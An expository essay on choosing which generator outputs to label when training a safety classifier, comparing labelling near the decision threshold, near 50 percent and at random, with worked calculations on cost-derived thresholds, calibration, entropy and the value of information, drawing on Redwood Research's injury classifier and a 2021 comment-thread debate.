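# Which model outputs to label when training a safety classifier: near the decision threshold, near 50 percent, or across the whole distribution

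## A safety classifier, its threshold and the labelling budget

A safety classifier reads an output from another model, the generator, and estimates the probability p that the output is unsafe. The generator is usually a large language model, and companies that offer such models to the public run safety classifiers between the model and its users. The system accepts an output if p is below a decision threshold t and rejects it otherwise. An output that the classifier rates 99 percent safe has p = 0.01.

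Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a small system of this kind in 2021. A language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier estimates the probability that the new sentence injures somebody or makes an existing injury worse. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system discards the sentence and draws another, giving up after 100 tries. Contractors labelled each completion as injurious, not injurious or unsure. The choice of injury was arbitrary. Redwood wanted a stand-in for a catastrophe that a system must never cause, and one that people without special training could recognise. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) described the work in progress and argued for labelling completions close to the threshold. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported the finished version in *Adversarial training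 for high-stakes reliability*.

The classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and those labels are scarce. A generator can produce as many outputs as needed, and scoring them takes little compute. But each label needs a person to read the output and apply a written definition of harm, and sometimes a second person to check. Redwood had two people label every completion in its test set, and a third label those on which the two disagreed. The gap between the number of outputs and the number of labels is even larger in commercial systems. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for sexual, hateful and violent text, among other categories. In each round of its experiments, OpenAI scored 500,000 samples of production traffic and chose about 2,000 to label, or one in 250.

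### Two kinds of error, and what a score means

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 outputs, 20 of them unsafe, and the classifier rejects 200, of which 19 are unsafe and 181 are safe. The unsafe output it accepts is a miss, or false negative. The 181 safe outputs it rejects are false rejections, or false positives. The single miss can be reported as 5 percent of unsafe outputs (1 in 20), which describes the classifier, or as about 0.1 percent of accepted outputs (1 in 800), which describes what users see.

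Lowering the threshold t blocks more harmful and harmless content, so it can only reduce misses and increase false rejections, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better scores, and new labels are one way to get them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an example from a deployed product. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier so broad that it blocked almost all biology queries. Two months later, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology-related blocks fell by about 85 percent. Raising the old classifier's threshold could have achieved the same reduction, but it would probably have let through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones.

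A classifier is calibrated if, among the outputs it gives probability p of being unsafe, a fraction p are unsafe. If 1,000 outputs all score 0.02 and about 20 of them are unsafe, the classifier is calibrated at that score. If only 5 are unsafe, it overstates the danger fourfold. If 100 are unsafe, it understates the danger fivefold, and a threshold based on its scores is laxer than it looks. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, a classifier that scored every output 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not separate any output from any other.

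Modern classifiers are not automatically calibrated, so their scores may not match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examines guard models, which are language models trained to judge text as safe or unsafe. These models answer with a word, so a user who wants a score has to compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible label words, and nothing in that step ensures that the score matches a frequency. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions into equal-width bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share of correct predictions, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The mismatch can be large. Redwood's public demonstration in 2021 rejected completions at a nominal 10 percent chance of injury, but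 Shlegeris warned that the classifier was "extremely uncalibrated" and that the real chance at that score was much lower.

### From costs to a threshold

If p is a true probability, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Write C_miss for the cost of accepting an unsafe output and C_reject for the cost of rejecting a safe one, and for the moment let correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting an output costs p × C_miss on average, because the cost arises only if the output is unsafe. Rejecting it costs (1 − p) × C_reject on average, because that cost arises only if the output is safe. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

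p × C_miss < (1 − p) × C_reject.

Moving the terms in p to the left gives p × (C_miss + C_reject) < C_reject, so the threshold is

t = C_reject / (C_reject + C_miss).

The threshold t depends only on the ratio of C_miss to C_reject, so whoever sets it has to decide how many false rejections are as bad as one miss but doesn't have to put a dollar value on either. If the two are equal, t is 0.5. With t = 0.01, the formula gives C_miss = 99 × C_reject, which means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false rejection. Accepting and rejecting then tie at the threshold, because 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a ratio of 9, and one of 0.001 to a ratio of 999.

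Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is the standard treatment of how to make decisions when some errors are worse than others. In his example, a bank may rationally refuse a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Elkan also observes that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, so their decision threshold is 0.5 by default. A safety classifier that blocks only outputs more likely to be unsafe than safe uses this default, and so treats a miss as no worse than a false rejection.

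The harm from a false rejection depends on what the system does next. Redwood's filter draws another completion, so a false rejection takes a little more computing time and perhaps leads to a slightly worse sentence. That made strict thresholds practical. At the thresholds that Ziegler and colleagues chose, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of all safe completions, and human raters still found the filtered stories nearly as good as the unfiltered ones. During resampling, the system discarded 50 to 60 percent of the completions it drew, so it needed roughly two to two and a half draws for each one it kept.

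Resampling changes the formula slightly, because rejecting an output incurs the cost of another draw whether or not the output was safe. Elkan makes a similar point about bank loans, where turning an applicant down has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If C_draw is the cost of another draw, accepting an output has an expected cost of p × C_miss and rejecting it costs C_draw, so the threshold is t = C_draw / C_miss. A threshold of 0.01 then implies a ratio of 100 instead of 99. The difference is too small to matter at strict thresholds, but at t = 0.5 the ratio would be 2 instead of 1.

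If the system does not resample, the user is refused an answer or gets a worse one. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes both outcomes for its current models. When a classifier declines a request, the request comes back as a refusal or, if the developer has arranged it, goes to another Claude model. Some categories have no recommended substitute, so the refusal stands. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, such as biology.

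Refusing a user is much worse than making one more draw, so C_reject is higher and the formula gives a higher t. Thresholds in these products can still be strict, because C_miss is higher too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company knows are probably harmless and blocks on purpose. Anthropic made the band wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For biology, it justified the resulting frustration by the possibility that misuse would be catastrophic. This is roughly the formula's trade-off between C_reject and C_miss, without published numbers for either.

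Many real thresholds are set to meet a target instead. Ziegler and colleagues had people compare filtered completions with unfiltered ones to find how strict the filter could be before quality suffered. A score of 50 percent meant that raters liked both equally well. They chose the lowest threshold that kept the lower end of the score's 95 percent confidence interval above 48 percent, which gave values between 0.17 and 0.21 percent. If these thresholds had been set by weighing how bad each error is, they would imply that a miss is roughly 480 to 570 times as bad as a false rejection. But nobody chose them for that reason, and the ratio would be valid only if scores that low were calibrated.

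A refusal rate can play the same role. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a defence Anthropic built against attempts to trick its models, reports a measured refusal rate of 0.05 percent on production traffic. To fix such a rate in advance, an operator would score 100,000 ordinary exchanges, sort them by score, and place t so that 50 lay above it. The scores only need to rank the exchanges sensibly. They need not be probabilities, so one can no longer infer from t how the operator weighs a miss against a false rejection.

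### Three ways to choose what to label

The choice of outputs takes place inside a loop that machine-learning researchers call pool-based active learning. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the cycle:

1. Train a classifier on the labels that exist so far.
2. Collect a large pool of unlabelled outputs and score them.
3. Select a small batch from the pool by some rule.
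4. Have people label the batch.
5. Add the new labels to the training set, retrain, and start again.

Markov and colleagues started the loop with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran it three times. The dispute here is only about the third step of the loop. The rules below can use the same pool, labellers and budget, and differ only in how they use the scores.

**Random sampling** ignores the scores and draws the batch from the pool at random, so the batch has the same make-up as the traffic, apart from chance variation. If 2 percent of outputs are unsafe, about 2 percent of the batch will be. Settles treats random sampling as the baseline that any more sophisticated rule should outperform.

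**Uncertainty sampling** selects the outputs in the pool whose p is closest to 0.5. Other measures of uncertainty include entropy (the average information that a label would supply, given the current probabilities) and the probability of the most likely label. With only two classes, safe and unsafe, all of these measures rank the outputs in the same order.

**Threshold-region sampling** labels outputs whose scores are close to the threshold t. The one-sided form labels only outputs that the system would barely accept, and the two-sided form also labels those it would barely reject. With t = 0.01, a one-sided band might run from 0.005 to 0.01 and a two-sided band from 0.005 to 0.02. Developers must also choose the width of the band and the scale for measuring closeness. The scale matters because 0.001 and 0.019 both differ from 0.01 by 0.009, but the first is a tenth of the threshold and the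 second is almost twice the threshold.

For a classifier that decides at 0.5, uncertainty sampling and two-sided threshold-region sampling are the same rule. Much of the older literature uses that threshold, so Settles can unambiguously describe uncertainty sampling as a focus on the examples nearest the decision boundary. That description no longer fits once costs or a quality target have moved the threshold t to 0.01, because an output with p = 0.5 then scores fifty times the threshold and the system rejects it by a wide margin.

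An operator can combine sampling rules. Markov and colleagues used random sampling, uncertainty sampling and a rule that drew at random from all outputs scoring above a cut-off, and they changed the mixture over time. The cut-off rule differs from threshold-region sampling because it is meant to find likely violations, so an output scored 0.99 is as likely to be picked as one just above the cut-off.

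Retraining changes the scores, so the outputs nearest to t in the second round are generally different from those in the first. If t is set to meet a target, it changes too, which is why Ziegler and colleagues set a new threshold for each of the four classifiers they compared.

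## The two arguments and what each assumes

*Redwood Research's current project* briefly argues for labelling outputs near the decision threshold. Shlegeris wants to find injurious completions that the classifier wrongly accepts, both to judge how reliable the classifier is and to train it further. One commenter argued for labelling outputs near 50 percent instead, and another defended the threshold. Shlegeris mentioned that Redwood had tried several active-learning strategies, but he gave no results, and the commenters reported no experiments.

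### Labelling what the system barely accepts

Shlegeris considers a system that accepts a completion only if the classifier is 99 percent sure that it is safe, so t = 0.01. He sees no point in labelling completions below 99 percent, because the system will reject them anyway. Above 99 percent, he would start with completions close to the threshold, labelling those rated 99.1 percent safe before those rated 99.9 percent. If the classifier is calibrated, completions rated 99.1 percent safe are nine times as likely to be unsafe as those rated 99.9 percent.

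The factor of nine follows from the definition of calibration. A completion that is 99.1 percent safe has p = 0.009, and one that is 99.9 percent safe has p = 0.001. If people label 1,000 completions at each score, they should find about 9 misses at p = 0.009 and 1 at p = 0.001. Finding one miss therefore takes about 111 labels near the threshold and 1,000 further away. A batch of 1,000 at p = 0.001 also has a 37 percent chance of containing no misses, while at p = 0.009 that chance is about 1 in 8,400.

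Even at the threshold, most labels are "safe". The system rejects every output with p above t, so if the scores are calibrated, the share of misses in a batch of accepted outputs should not exceed t. With t = 0.01, that is at most about 10 misses per 1,000 labels.

Labelling near the decision threshold can still find misses with far fewer labels than random sampling. Ziegler and colleagues tested their final classifier on about 100,000 completions, 2,447 of them injurious. With the threshold at 0.18 percent, the classifier accepted 2 of the injurious completions and roughly 73,700 of the safe ones. Finding one miss by labelling accepted completions at random would take about 37,000 labels, though an estimate based on two misses is rough. If scores near 0.18 percent were true probabilities, labelling just below the threshold would find a miss about every 550 labels.

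The advice depends less on calibration than the numbers do. Suppose the classifier overstates the danger tenfold at both scores. Labelers would find 0.9 misses per 1,000 labels at p = 0.009 and 0.1 at p = 0.001, and the ratio would still be nine. If the classifier is wrong by different factors at the two scores, the ratio changes, but labeling near the threshold still finds more misses as long as harm becomes more common as p rises. Redwood's classifier was badly miscalibrated at the time, so the ratio of nine is best read as an illustration.

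The advice to skip rejected outputs does not depend on calibration. A developer who only wants to find misses can skip rejected outputs because misses are, by definition, among the accepted ones. Labeling rejected outputs might still help with training, since it could change how the classifier scores accepted ones. Shlegeris has both purposes in mind but argues only from how often errors occur. He doesn't explain why rejected outputs would be useless for training, and the objection in the comments is mostly about training.

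### The objection that 50 percent is more informative

One commenter replied that the developer should label and train on outputs the classifier scores at 50 percent, because those labels are the most informative. The commenter was not sure exactly where the disagreement lay and approached it in several ways.

The commenter first supposed that safety was a matter of degree. A water company testing wells for lead against a legal limit is in roughly that position. It should measure wells close to the limit most carefully, because a small error there can change whether people may drink the water. If Redwood's task were like this, the commenter would have accepted labelling mainly outputs near the cut-off, with some from a wider range to help the classifier generalise.

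But in Redwood's task, somebody in the story either gets hurt or does not. A rating of 99 percent safe reflects what the classifier has learned so far. In the commenter's terms, the uncertainty is in the model and not in the world. The operator raises the acceptance threshold to get a margin of safety when the system is running. During training, the aim should be to reduce the classifier's uncertainty, and the threshold is irrelevant to that. The commenter added that some outputs rated below 99 percent are perfectly safe and could be valuable training data, which a developer who labels only accepted outputs would never use.

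The premise is close to right for this task. Redwood's contractors could also answer "unsure", but Ziegler and colleagues counted those answers as injurious in training, so the classifier learned from yes-or-no labels even where people had doubts. The threshold may still matter for training, though. The system uses only the score to accept or reject a new output, comparing it with t, so the harm from the classifier's ignorance depends on which side of t an unsafe output falls.

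The premise does explain why retraining changes which outputs lie near the threshold. Retraining can change an output's score a lot even though the text stays the same, whereas a well with lead close to the limit stays close to it however good the instruments become. Retraining also changes which outputs score around 0.5, so this is no reason to prefer one region to the other.

### How much information a label carries

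The commenter's claim about information is easy to check. In information theory, an event with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of surprise when it happens. An event that was certain carries none, a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. Before anybody labels an output, there are two possible answers, "unsafe" with probability p and "safe" with probability 1 − p. The average surprise, or entropy, is

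H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.5, either label carries 1 bit, so H is 1 bit. At p = 0.01, an "unsafe" label carries 6.64 bits but comes up only once in 100 labels, and a "safe" label carries about 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

| p | Surprise if unsafe (bits) | Surprise if safe (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
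| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 0.009 | 6.80 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

By this measure, a label at 0.5 carries about twelve times as much information as one at 0.01, and the commenter is right that no other score carries more than 0.5. The table also shows that a label at p = 0.009 carries 6.5 times as much information as one at p = 0.001, so a developer who had already decided to label only accepted outputs would choose the same ones by entropy as by Shlegeris's rule. The two sides disagree only about whether to label outputs that the system rejects.

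Entropy measures how hard a label is to predict, not how much knowing it would improve the system's decisions. Suppose a careless labeller ignores the text and tosses a coin for every output. Each label then has a full bit of entropy, because nobody could have predicted it, but a million of them would teach the classifier nothing about harm. Some outputs with p near 0.5 may be a little like this, if the text is so ambiguous that careful labellers split evenly.

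The formula for H includes neither the threshold t nor the costs of the two errors. H(0.01) equals H(0.99), even though with t = 0.01 the system rejects an output at 0.99 by a wide margin and barely rejects one at 0.01. An operator who treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false rejection would get the same ranking of outputs as one who treats the errors as equally bad.

The information argument also assumes that the classifier's scores are calibrated, which is the condition Shlegeris attached to his factor of nine. If only 10 percent of the outputs with a score of 0.5 are unsafe, someone who knew this could predict most of the labels, and each label would provide an average of 0.47 bits of information instead of 1.

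### The reply and the rejoinder

Another commenter answered that the developer's goal is to make fewer errors at the decision threshold, which is different from maximising information. The commenter compared two improvements to the score of an unsafe output. Moving it from 50 to 0 percent safe has no value in itself, because the system rejects the output either way. Moving it from 99.1 to 98.9 percent safe is a change 1/250 as large, but it turns an acceptance into a rejection and prevents a miss.

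The same commenter called it a waste of labelling time to work out whether a knifing is slightly more violent than a shooting, at 50.1 against 49.9 percent. The commenter who favoured 50 percent objected that labels don't record whether one sentence is slightly more violent than another. The right answer is 0 or 100 percent, and a number in between expresses the classifier's doubt. This is a fair criticism of the example, but the argument about decisions still holds. A move from p = 0.009 to p = 0.011 is also only a change in the classifier's doubt, and it still determines whether the system lets the output through.

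A weakness of the reply is that it considers only the labelled output's score. People already know whether that output is harmful, and a generator that writes fresh text will seldom produce it again. The misses worth preventing are among outputs that nobody has labelled. To prevent them, a label at the threshold has to raise the scores of similar unsafe outputs that are also just below t. The reply therefore depends on labels generalising, as the case for 50 percent does, though perhaps over a shorter distance.

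It also assumes that retraining moves scores by small amounts. If a round of training shifts most scores by a fifth of their value, an unsafe output at p = 0.009 can cross the threshold, but one at p = 0.001 cannot. If it can multiply some scores by 50, outputs much further away can cross too. A third commenter's toy models gave different answers depending on how far a label moves the score.

In the rejoinder, the commenter who favoured 50 percent pointed out that the reply had considered only unsafe outputs. If the classifier is calibrated, half of the outputs at p = 0.5 are safe, and the system is rejecting all of them. Lowering a safe output's score below the threshold changes a decision, just as raising an unsafe output's score above it does. The commenter expected lowering the scores of safe outputs to make the system more likely to produce something safe.

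Accepting more safe outputs slightly reduces the share of harmful text that users see. In the earlier example, a system accepted 800 outputs, of which 1 was unsafe, and wrongly rejected 181 safe ones. If better scores let it accept 100 of those 181, it would accept 900 outputs, still with 1 unsafe, and the harmful share would fall from 1 in 800 to 1 in 900. Catching the unsafe output would bring that share to zero. The main benefit of accepting more safe outputs is therefore that the system wastes fewer draws or refuses fewer people.

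The importance of that depends on how bad a false rejection is, and Redwood's filter is an extreme case. On the test set of Ziegler and colleagues, the final classifier wrongly rejected about 23,900 safe completions and missed 2 injurious ones, yet raters noticed almost no loss of quality. The two misses matter more in total than the false rejections only if one miss is more than about 12,000 times as bad as one false rejection. That is easy to accept for Redwood's filter, but much harder for a chatbot that refuses to answer a nurse's ordinary question about a drug. The reply therefore holds for Redwood, which could ignore the safe outputs at 50 percent, but not for many other operators.

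The rejoinder's other claim is that taking the classifier from 50 percent to certainty on an unsafe output helps it tell good outputs from bad in general. The commenter conceded that this doesn't help with that particular output, but considered the general improvement more important.

*Redwood Research's current project* lists a failure in which a character aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the next sentence says only that it had the expected effect. The classifier accepted that sentence as non-injurious. Suppose the pool contained other sentences in which the reader has to infer the injury, and the classifier scored many of them near 0.5. People would label a good share of them injurious, and after retraining the classifier might recognize implied injuries in general, including the one in the gunshot sentence. Or it might learn only a few phrases from the new examples and still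 accept the gunshot sentence. Neither the commenter nor the other side gave a reason to expect the outcome that would support their view. Which outcome occurs is an empirical question, and if false rejections do little harm, the case for labeling near 50 percent depends mostly on the answer.

### Where uncertainty sampling comes from

The preference for 0.5 was 27 years old when the commenter appealed to it. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave uncertainty sampling its name. They wanted to sort text into categories without paying people to read all of it. As with safety classifiers, the category they were looking for was rare. If 1 text in 1,000 belongs to a category and people can label only 500, a random sample will usually contain no examples of that category for the classifier to learn from.

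An existing alternative, which Lewis and Gale called relevance sampling, was to label the texts that the classifier rated most likely to belong to the target class. It finds members of the class, but it tends to select near-copies of what the classifier already recognises, and it works less well as the classifier improves. Researchers in learning theory had analysed a different algorithm, which requests a label only when two randomly chosen classifiers, both consistent with the labels so far, disagree about an example. Its error falls exponentially with the number of labels under certain assumptions, including error-free labels and the existence of a perfect classifier. Lewis and Gale considered these assumptions problematic for real tasks. They kept the idea of labelling doubtful cases, but used a single classifier's estimate of its own certainty.

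In each round, their algorithm took half of the batch from just above 0.5 and half from just below, which limited the number of exact duplicates. They also cited some evidence that training on pairs of examples from opposite sides of a decision boundary is useful.

Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on 371,454 Associated Press headlines, holding back 51,991 of them for evaluation. Each of the ten categories covered between 0.07 and 0.5 percent of the headlines. Every run began with 3 known members of the category and added 4 labels in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999. They rated the classifiers on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true members found with the share of selections that were correct. For the category on Burma, the classifier scored 0.65 with uncertainty sampling, 0.20 with relevance sampling, and 0.46 when trained on all 319,463 headlines in the training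 set. Classifiers trained on 1,000 randomly chosen headlines were very poor in most categories. In some cases, Lewis and Gale needed to label 500 times as many headlines to match uncertainty sampling when they chose the headlines at random.

The factor of 500 probably overstates the method's advantage. In six of the ten categories, a classifier trained on 999 chosen labels beat one trained on the complete set, which contained all the same headlines and hundreds of thousands more. The authors noted that more data should not make a classifier worse, so something in their training procedure was failing to use large samples well. They suspected the step that selects which words the classifier uses. In one category no sampling rule worked, and the results varied a good deal with the three starting examples.

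Lewis and Gale give a general rule for making decisions from the costs of the two errors, equivalent to the formula for t above. In their tests, however, they gave both errors the same cost, so the classifier decided at 0.5. Uncertainty sampling and two-sided threshold-region sampling are the same at that threshold, so the results support both methods equally well.

If anything, their reasoning supports labelling near the threshold. They compared their method to an older practice of training on examples that a classifier gets wrong. With unlabelled data, nobody knows which examples those are, so one has to guess from the classifier's own scores. A calibrated classifier that decides at 0.5 is most likely to be wrong about outputs that score near 0.5. If it decides at 0.01 instead, an accepted output with score p is wrong with probability p, which is highest just below the threshold, and a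 rejected output is wrong with probability 1 − p, which is highest just above it. Labelling likely errors would therefore mean choosing outputs on both sides of 0.01.

Their worry about rare categories is a reason to label near 0.5. About 500 of 1,000 outputs labelled at p = 0.5 would be unsafe, compared with about 9 of 1,000 at p = 0.009. If a classifier performs badly because its training data covers too few kinds of harm, a batch from around 0.5 supplies about 55 times as many unsafe examples, though the system already rejects all of them. Ziegler and colleagues had a shortage of this sort and compensated by repeating their injurious examples up to five times in training. The repetition seemed to help in a preliminary experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

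### The assumptions side by side

The table lists the assumptions behind each position. The threshold column combines Shlegeris's advice with the reply that defended it, and the 50 percent column combines the objection to that advice with the answer to the reply.

| | Label just below the threshold | Label near 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibration** | The factor of nine needs calibrated scores. The preference for 99.1 over 99.9 percent needs only that harm becomes more common as p rises. | A label is worth a full bit only if about half of the outputs at that score are unsafe. The claim that half of them are safe needs the same condition. |
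| **Cost of false rejections** | Low enough to ignore, so that accepting more safe outputs is not worth any labels. | High enough to make accepting more safe outputs worthwhile. If the cost is low, the case rests on generalisation alone. |
| **Generalisation** | Labels shift scores by small amounts, mostly for similar outputs that are also near t. | Labels at 0.5 teach distinctions that carry over to unsafe outputs the system now accepts. |
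| **Purpose of the labels** | Finding misses, which can only be among accepted outputs. Using the same labels for training needs a separate argument. | Teaching the classifier. With t = 0.01, the system rejects everything near 0.5, so these labels can't reveal a miss. |

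## What a label is worth for the one output it settles

Suppose the classifier's scores are calibrated, and a label reveals for certain whether one output is unsafe without changing the score of any other output. Then the label has value only if it changes what the system does with that output.

If the system was going to accept the output, a "safe" label changes nothing. An "unsafe" label, which has probability p, makes the system reject the output and saves C_miss, so labeling is worth p × C_miss on average. If the system was going to reject the output, only a "safe" label changes the decision. It has probability 1 − p and saves C_reject, so labeling is worth (1 − p) × C_reject on average.

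These two amounts are also the expected costs of accepting and of rejecting without a label, which the operator compared to derive t. A system with a cost-derived threshold always takes the cheaper option, so the value of a label is the smaller of the two:

V(p) = min(p × C_miss, (1 − p) × C_reject).

V rises with p up to the threshold t, where accepting and rejecting are equally good in expectation, and falls after it. Decision theorists call V the expected value of perfect information. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) credits the idea to Howard's work in the 1960s and defines it as the most that a decision maker would pay to learn a fact before acting. V is never negative, because a decision maker can always ignore what they have learned.

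The table uses a threshold of 0.01, with C_miss = 99 and C_reject = 1, so the unit of value is one false rejection.

| p | Decision without the label | Chance that the label changes it | Saving if it does | Value of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Accept | 0.001 | 99 | 0.099 |
| 0.009 | Accept | 0.009 | 99 | 0.891 |
| 0.01 | Tie | 0.01 if accepted, 0.99 if rejected | 99 or 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | Reject | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
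| 0.5 | Reject | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | Reject | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A label's value falls much faster on the accepted side of the threshold than on the rejected side. It drops to half its peak at p = 0.005, half a percentage point below the threshold, but on the rejected side it reaches half only at p = 0.505. A label at 0.5 is therefore worth about five times as much as one at 0.001. V(0.5) is always half of C_reject, and the peak is (1 − t) × C_reject, so a label at 50 percent has about half the peak value whether t is 0.01 or 0.001.

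Both sides of the 2021 thread were partly right. Shlegeris ranks accepted outputs correctly, putting those that are 99.1 percent likely to be safe well ahead of those at 99.9 percent. But he would skip every rejected output, even though labels just above the threshold are worth as much as labels just below it. The commenter who favoured 50 percent was right that labels there have value, but by the same argument labels closer to t have more. A thousand labels at p = 0.5 would free about 500 safe outputs that the system was going to reject, while a thousand at p = 0.02 would free about 980. A thousand at p = 0.009 would catch about 9 unsafe outputs that the system was going to accept, which is worth as much as preventing 891 false rejections.

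If the two errors are equally bad, V is proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p. V is highest at p = 0.5 and ranks outputs in the same order as uncertainty sampling. Under these assumptions, the commenter's rule is therefore correct for a system whose decision threshold is 50 percent.

Labels also cost money. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (Hughes, Bull and colleagues, 2022) studies sensors that monitor structures such as bridges, where getting a label means sending an engineer to look. Its rule is to order an inspection whenever the expected value exceeds the cost. Applied to the table, with a label that costs a fifth as much as a false rejection, the rule would select every output with p between about 0.002 and 0.8. That band includes 0.5, but an operator with a fixed budget would label outputs nearer the threshold first.

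### Labellers who make mistakes

So far the labeller has always been right. Doctors have studied the same calculation for tests that are sometimes wrong, with illness in place of harm and treatment in place of rejection. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the value of such a test on either side of the treatment threshold. In the terms used here, if labellers recognise a fraction s of unsafe outputs and a fraction r of safe ones, following their label gains

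- s × p × C_miss − (1 − r) × (1 − p) × C_reject for an accepted output, and
- r × (1 − p) × C_reject − (1 − s) × p × C_miss for a rejected one.

The subtracted terms are the harm from wrong labels, which make the system reject safe outputs or let unsafe ones through. If either expression is negative, the operator is better off ignoring the label, which is then worth nothing.

With s and r both at 95 percent, a label at the threshold is still worth 0.89, and one at 0.009 is worth 0.80. At 0.1, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.36, and at 0.5 it falls to zero. Of 1,000 outputs with p = 0.5, 500 are unsafe, and the labellers would call 25 of the unsafe outputs and 475 of the safe ones safe. An output that they called safe would therefore still have a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, five times the threshold, so the system should still reject it. *DECIDE-Lab*, which applies the theory to laboratory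 tests, states the general rule that a test has positive value only if at least one possible result would change the action.

With labellers this good, labels can change decisions only for outputs scored between about 0.0005 and 0.16. In medicine, the lower end of such a range is called the testing threshold and the upper end is called the test-treatment threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer introduced both, and that a doctor should rule out the disease without a test below the testing threshold and treat without a test above the test-treatment threshold.

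The range is lopsided because a wrong "safe" label on a rejected output causes a miss, which is 99 times as bad as the false rejection that a correct "safe" label prevents. Labels at 50 percent are worth something only if labellers overlook fewer than about 1 in 100 unsafe outputs. Extra checking, like the second and third readings in Redwood's test set, can bring a team closer to that standard, but it makes each label more expensive. A label at 50 percent therefore keeps half of the peak value only if the labellers are very reliable.

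### How far a label moves the score

A third commenter on Shlegeris's post tried a similar calculation with two toy models. In one, the scores are calibrated, training on one output's label doesn't change the scores of others, and the classifier fits its training data perfectly, so retraining moves a labelled output's score to the correct answer. As in the calculation behind V, a label's average benefit is then the chance that the current prediction is wrong multiplied by the harm from that error.

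The commenter at first believed that the result did not depend on the decision threshold, but later added a correction because the formula had treated the more likely class as the classifier's prediction, which amounts to deciding at 50 percent. In the correction, the commenter also claimed that labels move outputs from rejected to accepted only if the outputs are near 50 percent, and that such moves gain little when false rejections do little harm. Taken literally, the claim about 50 percent is wrong under the commenter's own assumptions, because a label at p = 0.02 moves an output from rejected to accepted 98 times in 100, nearly twice as often as one at p = 0.5.

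The other toy model assumes that retraining shifts a score by at most a small amount, epsilon. With t = 0.01 and an epsilon of 0.002, only outputs between 0.008 and 0.012 can change sides, so labeling any other output has no value. As epsilon shrinks, the developer should label outputs closer to the threshold, no matter how harmful the errors are. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows a similar general result in economics: information is especially valuable to someone who is undecided between actions, since even a little of it can settle the choice.

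For the labelled output, it is better to assume that the label fully corrects any error. Even if retraining barely moves the score, the operator can store the label and override the score when the same text appears again. Small shifts in score are more plausible for other outputs that resemble the labelled one.

The size of a shift also depends on the scale used to measure it. Neural classifiers commonly compute a score in log-odds before converting it to a probability, so a shift can be measured by how much retraining multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe. A tenfold change would be enough to move outputs scored between about 0.001 and 0.09 across a threshold of 0.01. An output at 0.5 would need its odds to fall by a factor of 99. By this measure, 0.5 is much further from the threshold than 0.001 is, even though a label at 0.5 is worth more if it corrects the score completely. The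 commenter expected real retraining to be more complicated than either toy model.

### When the threshold does not match the costs

An operator who accepts outputs with some risk is implicitly treating C_reject, the cost of a false rejection, as greater than zero. If C_reject were zero, V would be zero for everything the system rejects, and this would be the simplest case for ignoring rejected outputs. The cost formula would also give t = 0, so the system should reject every output with any chance of being unsafe. It would then produce almost nothing, and there would be no misses left to find.

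In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris allows the classifier to be confused by many harmless outputs, as long as it doesn't reject so many safe ones that quality falls substantially. One false rejection does almost no harm, but each one counts toward that limit.

Suppose an operator can refuse only a fixed number of outputs and sets the threshold t at 0.01 to stay within that limit. If a label shows that a rejected output at 0.5 is safe, the system can accept it and instead refuse an output just below the threshold, which has about a 1 percent chance of being unsafe. An output at 0.5 turns out to be safe half the time, so labeling it prevents 0.005 misses on average. An output just above the threshold is safe about 99 percent of the time, so labeling it prevents about 0.0099.

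Labeling an accepted output at 0.009 has a 0.9 percent chance of revealing a miss. Rejecting that output uses up a refusal, so the system has to release another output at about 0.01, and the label prevents a net 0.0089 misses on average. These are the values in the table divided by 100. An operator who has never decided how bad a false rejection is should therefore rank labels in the same order as one who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, as long as the operator resets the threshold to keep using the whole budget.

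A label can be worth more if the operator could move the threshold but has left it in the wrong place. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, but the system still uses the default threshold of 0.5. It accepts an output at p = 0.1, with an expected loss of 9.9. A label would save 9.9 on average, ten times the highest value in the table. But moving the threshold to 0.01 would save 9 of that without a label, because the system would then reject the output, with an expected loss of 0.9. A label would then save the remaining 0.9.

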